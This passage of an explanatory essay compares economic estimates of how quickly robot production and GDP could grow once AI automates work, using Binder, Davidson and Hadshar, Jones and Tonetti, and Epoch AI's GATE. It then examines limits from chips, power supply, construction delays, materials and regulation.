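Binder models the change with an imaginary planner who decides how much each industry should consume, replace and expand. In the model, electricity is the slowest important industry to grow, because it is already large and power stations are expensive. It doubles in about four years and again in another two. American power generation, by comparison, has roughly doubled since 1980. Robot production reaches tens of millions within a few years, compared with about 55,000 humanoids in 2026.

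The four years begin only when machines can do all the necessary work. The figure also assumes a planner who knows from the start which industries to expand. Real investors would have to find out, and some would wait to see whether the boom lasted. Four years is therefore closer to a best case than a forecast. But the data-centre boom is already adding power stations and electrical equipment, which would give the expansion a head start.

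### Estimates from the cost of a factory and a robot

Davidson and Hadshar make two rougher estimates of how quickly robots could double in number. They assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies. Both estimates are about a year.

The first compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The published note has billions instead of trillions, which must be a mistake, because all private US buildings and equipment were worth about $27 trillion in Binder's data. Manufacturers therefore take about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, mainly because they think AI could make factories two to four times as productive.

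Compound growth would also shorten the doubling time. If new capital started work immediately, the same figures would put it at about 1.4 years, ignoring wear. But factories also make food, medicine and furniture, which can't be used to build more factories. Factories also depend on mines and power stations, which are outside manufacturing. Binder's method accounts for both.

The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so it earns $240,000 a year and pays back its $100,000 cost in five months. They lengthen the payback time to between one and two years because new robot factories would be expensive to build so quickly. They then halve that figure because AI could do the design and management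 that people now do.

Today's robots are far from twice as productive as people. If the same robot worked at half an average person's speed, it would earn $60,000 a year and take 20 months to pay for itself, before any of the other adjustments. Its earnings would also fall as more robots competed for the same work. Davidson and Hadshar rightly give this estimate less weight.

The agreement between these estimates and Binder's is weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar say that Binder and a colleague suggested the first method. Davidson and Hadshar also conclude that the doubling time is likely "on the order of a few years", which is longer than either estimate. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years.

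They expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Judging by how costs have fallen in other industries, they think robots would double in number between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. The doubling time might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals prove that fast self-reproduction is physically possible, but making robots, unlike breeding animals, requires chip factories.

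### Forecasts for the whole economy

In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, GDP growth rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075 if machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do. The results are almost the same for most of this century whether machines eventually do every task or people always do 3 percent of them.

In the other simulation, all machines improve as fast as computers have, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. If machines can eventually do every task, growth accelerates so much that income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Income can't actually be infinite, so this result means only that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually slows again.

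Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post about a talk by Jones, puts growth at 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario, up from just under 10 percent in the March version of the paper. The blogger expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by then.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI investment and economic growth reinforce each other. Investment pays for computing power and research, which let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest. With the default settings, the simulated world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, according to Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*.

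This isn't a realistic forecast for next year, because nobody has invested as the planner would. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* puts the model's best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project.

GATE also provides very little evidence about whether robots will limit growth. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model lets AI without a body replace people in every task, including the many that would require robots. According to the paper, separating manual from cognitive tasks would probably matter a lot, but good measurements of the value of physical tasks don't exist.

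Other simplifications make GATE's growth too fast. The model leaves out shortages of training data and regulation, and it represents limits on energy and chip factories only crudely. But it also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, and including that progress would make growth faster.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The table compares the assumptions behind the estimates.

| Estimate | When machines can do every task | What it measures | How much is reinvested | Result |
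|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | From the start | Physical output | All or about half | Doubles in one to two years |
| Davidson and Hadshar | From the start | Number of robots | All | Doubles in about a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns | After 2100, if ever | GDP | 20% of GDP | 2.5% growth in 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-like progress | Before 2060, if ever | GDP | 20% of GDP | Explosive growth by about 2060 |
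| *GATE*, default settings | Gradually, without needing robots | GDP | Planner decides | 23% growth in 2027 |

Much of the gap arises because Binder asks what happens after full automation, while Jones and Tonetti simulate the decades before it. Jones writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold output back.

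The economist Tom Cunningham makes the same point with simpler arithmetic in *Taking AGI Literally*. Cunningham assumes that AI workers can do everything people can, including physical work through robots, and that the total workforce doubles every year. He calculates that GDP would grow by a third in a year even before investment caught up. However, the standard formula gives 59 percent if labour earns two thirds of income, as he assumes. Economists who expect modest growth must therefore expect such AI to be decades away, and Cunningham asks why they are so confident.

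But timing is only part of the explanation. RAND, a research organisation, compared simulations in which AI can replace people completely with simulations in which it only assists them. Replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth, and a median of 2.6, far less than the economy would need to double every year or two.

Part of the remaining gap comes from measuring different things. Suppose people spend half their money on things robots make and half on services that only people can provide. If the output of robot-made things doubles in a year and services stay the same, GDP grows by about 41 percent. If robot-made things have become so cheap that they account for 10 percent of spending, the same doubling raises GDP by just 7 percent. Binder's economy could therefore produce twice as many machines every year while GDP grew much more slowly.

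A reader's comment on *On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for missing this effect. GATE has only one consumer good, so in the model plentiful, cheap manufactured goods can fully make up for a shortage of human care.

Growth depends just as much on how much output is reinvested. Jones and Tonetti fix investment at 20 percent of GDP. Their capital stock starts at 2.5 times yearly GDP, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. If machines did all the work but these numbers stayed the same, investment would add 8 percent to the capital stock each year, wear would remove 5 percent, and the economy would grow by 3 percent. Investing half of GDP would raise yearly growth to 15 percent, and investing all of it would raise growth to 35 percent, enough to double output about every two years.

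This is still slower than most of Binder's estimates, probably because Binder's economy stops building houses and shops, which use a lot of capital but don't help make machines. Binder's assumption that technology stops improving doesn't explain the gap, because it slows growth.

People would probably invest much more than 20 percent of GDP if new machines paid for themselves within a year or two. But very few countries have ever invested even half of their GDP, so a doubling time of two or three years seems more plausible than one year, at least at first.

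### Limits other than robots

Growth this fast would require hundreds of industries to expand together, and if one can't keep up, the result can be a shortage like that of memory chips in 2026. AI companies have outbid phone makers for the chips, which has made phones and computers more expensive. In a robot boom, investors might similarly outbid consumers for steel, motors and electricity.

High prices encourage chip makers to build more plants, but an advanced plant takes years to build and equip. The number of chips that an automated economy would need is also very uncertain. Binder assumes that one server complex costing $425,000 can replace about 130 workers. The figure of 130 comes from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of about a hundred in either direction. If the estimate is a hundred times too low, each server complex would replace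 little more than one worker, and chips could become a much tighter limit than robots.

**Power supply** would limit growth more if countries stopped burning fossil fuels. In the first part of Binder's study, switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18, and switching to nuclear lengthens it to 17. These figures leave out consumption and construction delays. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable solar power. Without longer storage, which would require more batteries, many factories would have to stop at night.

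Construction time matters more as growth gets faster. If machines could expand at a rate k without delays, and new capital takes an average of T years to start work, the actual growth rate g satisfies g = k × e^(−gT). With k = 1 and a delay of six months, g is 0.70. Making the machines ten times as productive raises g to 2.65, less than four times as high, because each new factory still takes six months to start work.

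Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, though most factories take one to two years. The average delay before buildings and equipment are put to use is shorter than the whole project, because some of the equipment arrives near the end. Even an average delay of two years for buildings would lengthen Binder's doubling time from 11 months to only 17. Construction delays therefore rule out an economy that doubles every few weeks, but not one that doubles every year or two.

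Materials would limit how long fast growth could last more than how quickly it could begin. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so expensive ore wouldn't slow the economy much at first. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, but copper is scarcer. Ore mined today contains about 0.5 percent copper, down from 2 percent in 1900. In an economy ten times today's size, that might fall to 0.15 percent, close to the point where extraction becomes vastly more expensive, though aluminium could replace copper in most wiring.

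Oil would run short sooner. Binder estimates that building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil reserves. Companies could replace oil with liquid fuel made from coal or gas, or switch to electricity. But an economy that doubles every year becomes four times as large in two years and ten times as large in a little over three, which leaves very little time to replace a scarce material.

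**Regulation** could cause long delays even if no country banned robots. Mines, power lines and factories need permits, and Binder's estimate of four to eight months assumes AGI eliminates the time spent on permits. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment, but argues that a lasting ban would be very hard to maintain because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer.

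The argument that countries would copy a faster-growing neighbour is strong but not conclusive. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, although France, next door, gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. A country would be much more tempted to copy a neighbour whose industry doubled every year. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so the governments that control those companies could slow down every other country.

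Demand for physical goods could absorb much growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People might also want larger homes, more travel and things that don't yet exist. But people who lose their jobs can't buy these things unless they own some of the machines or receive money from those who do.

Growth could stay fast even while many people remained poor, because governments competing for military power, or companies competing for markets, could keep using most of their machines to build more machines.
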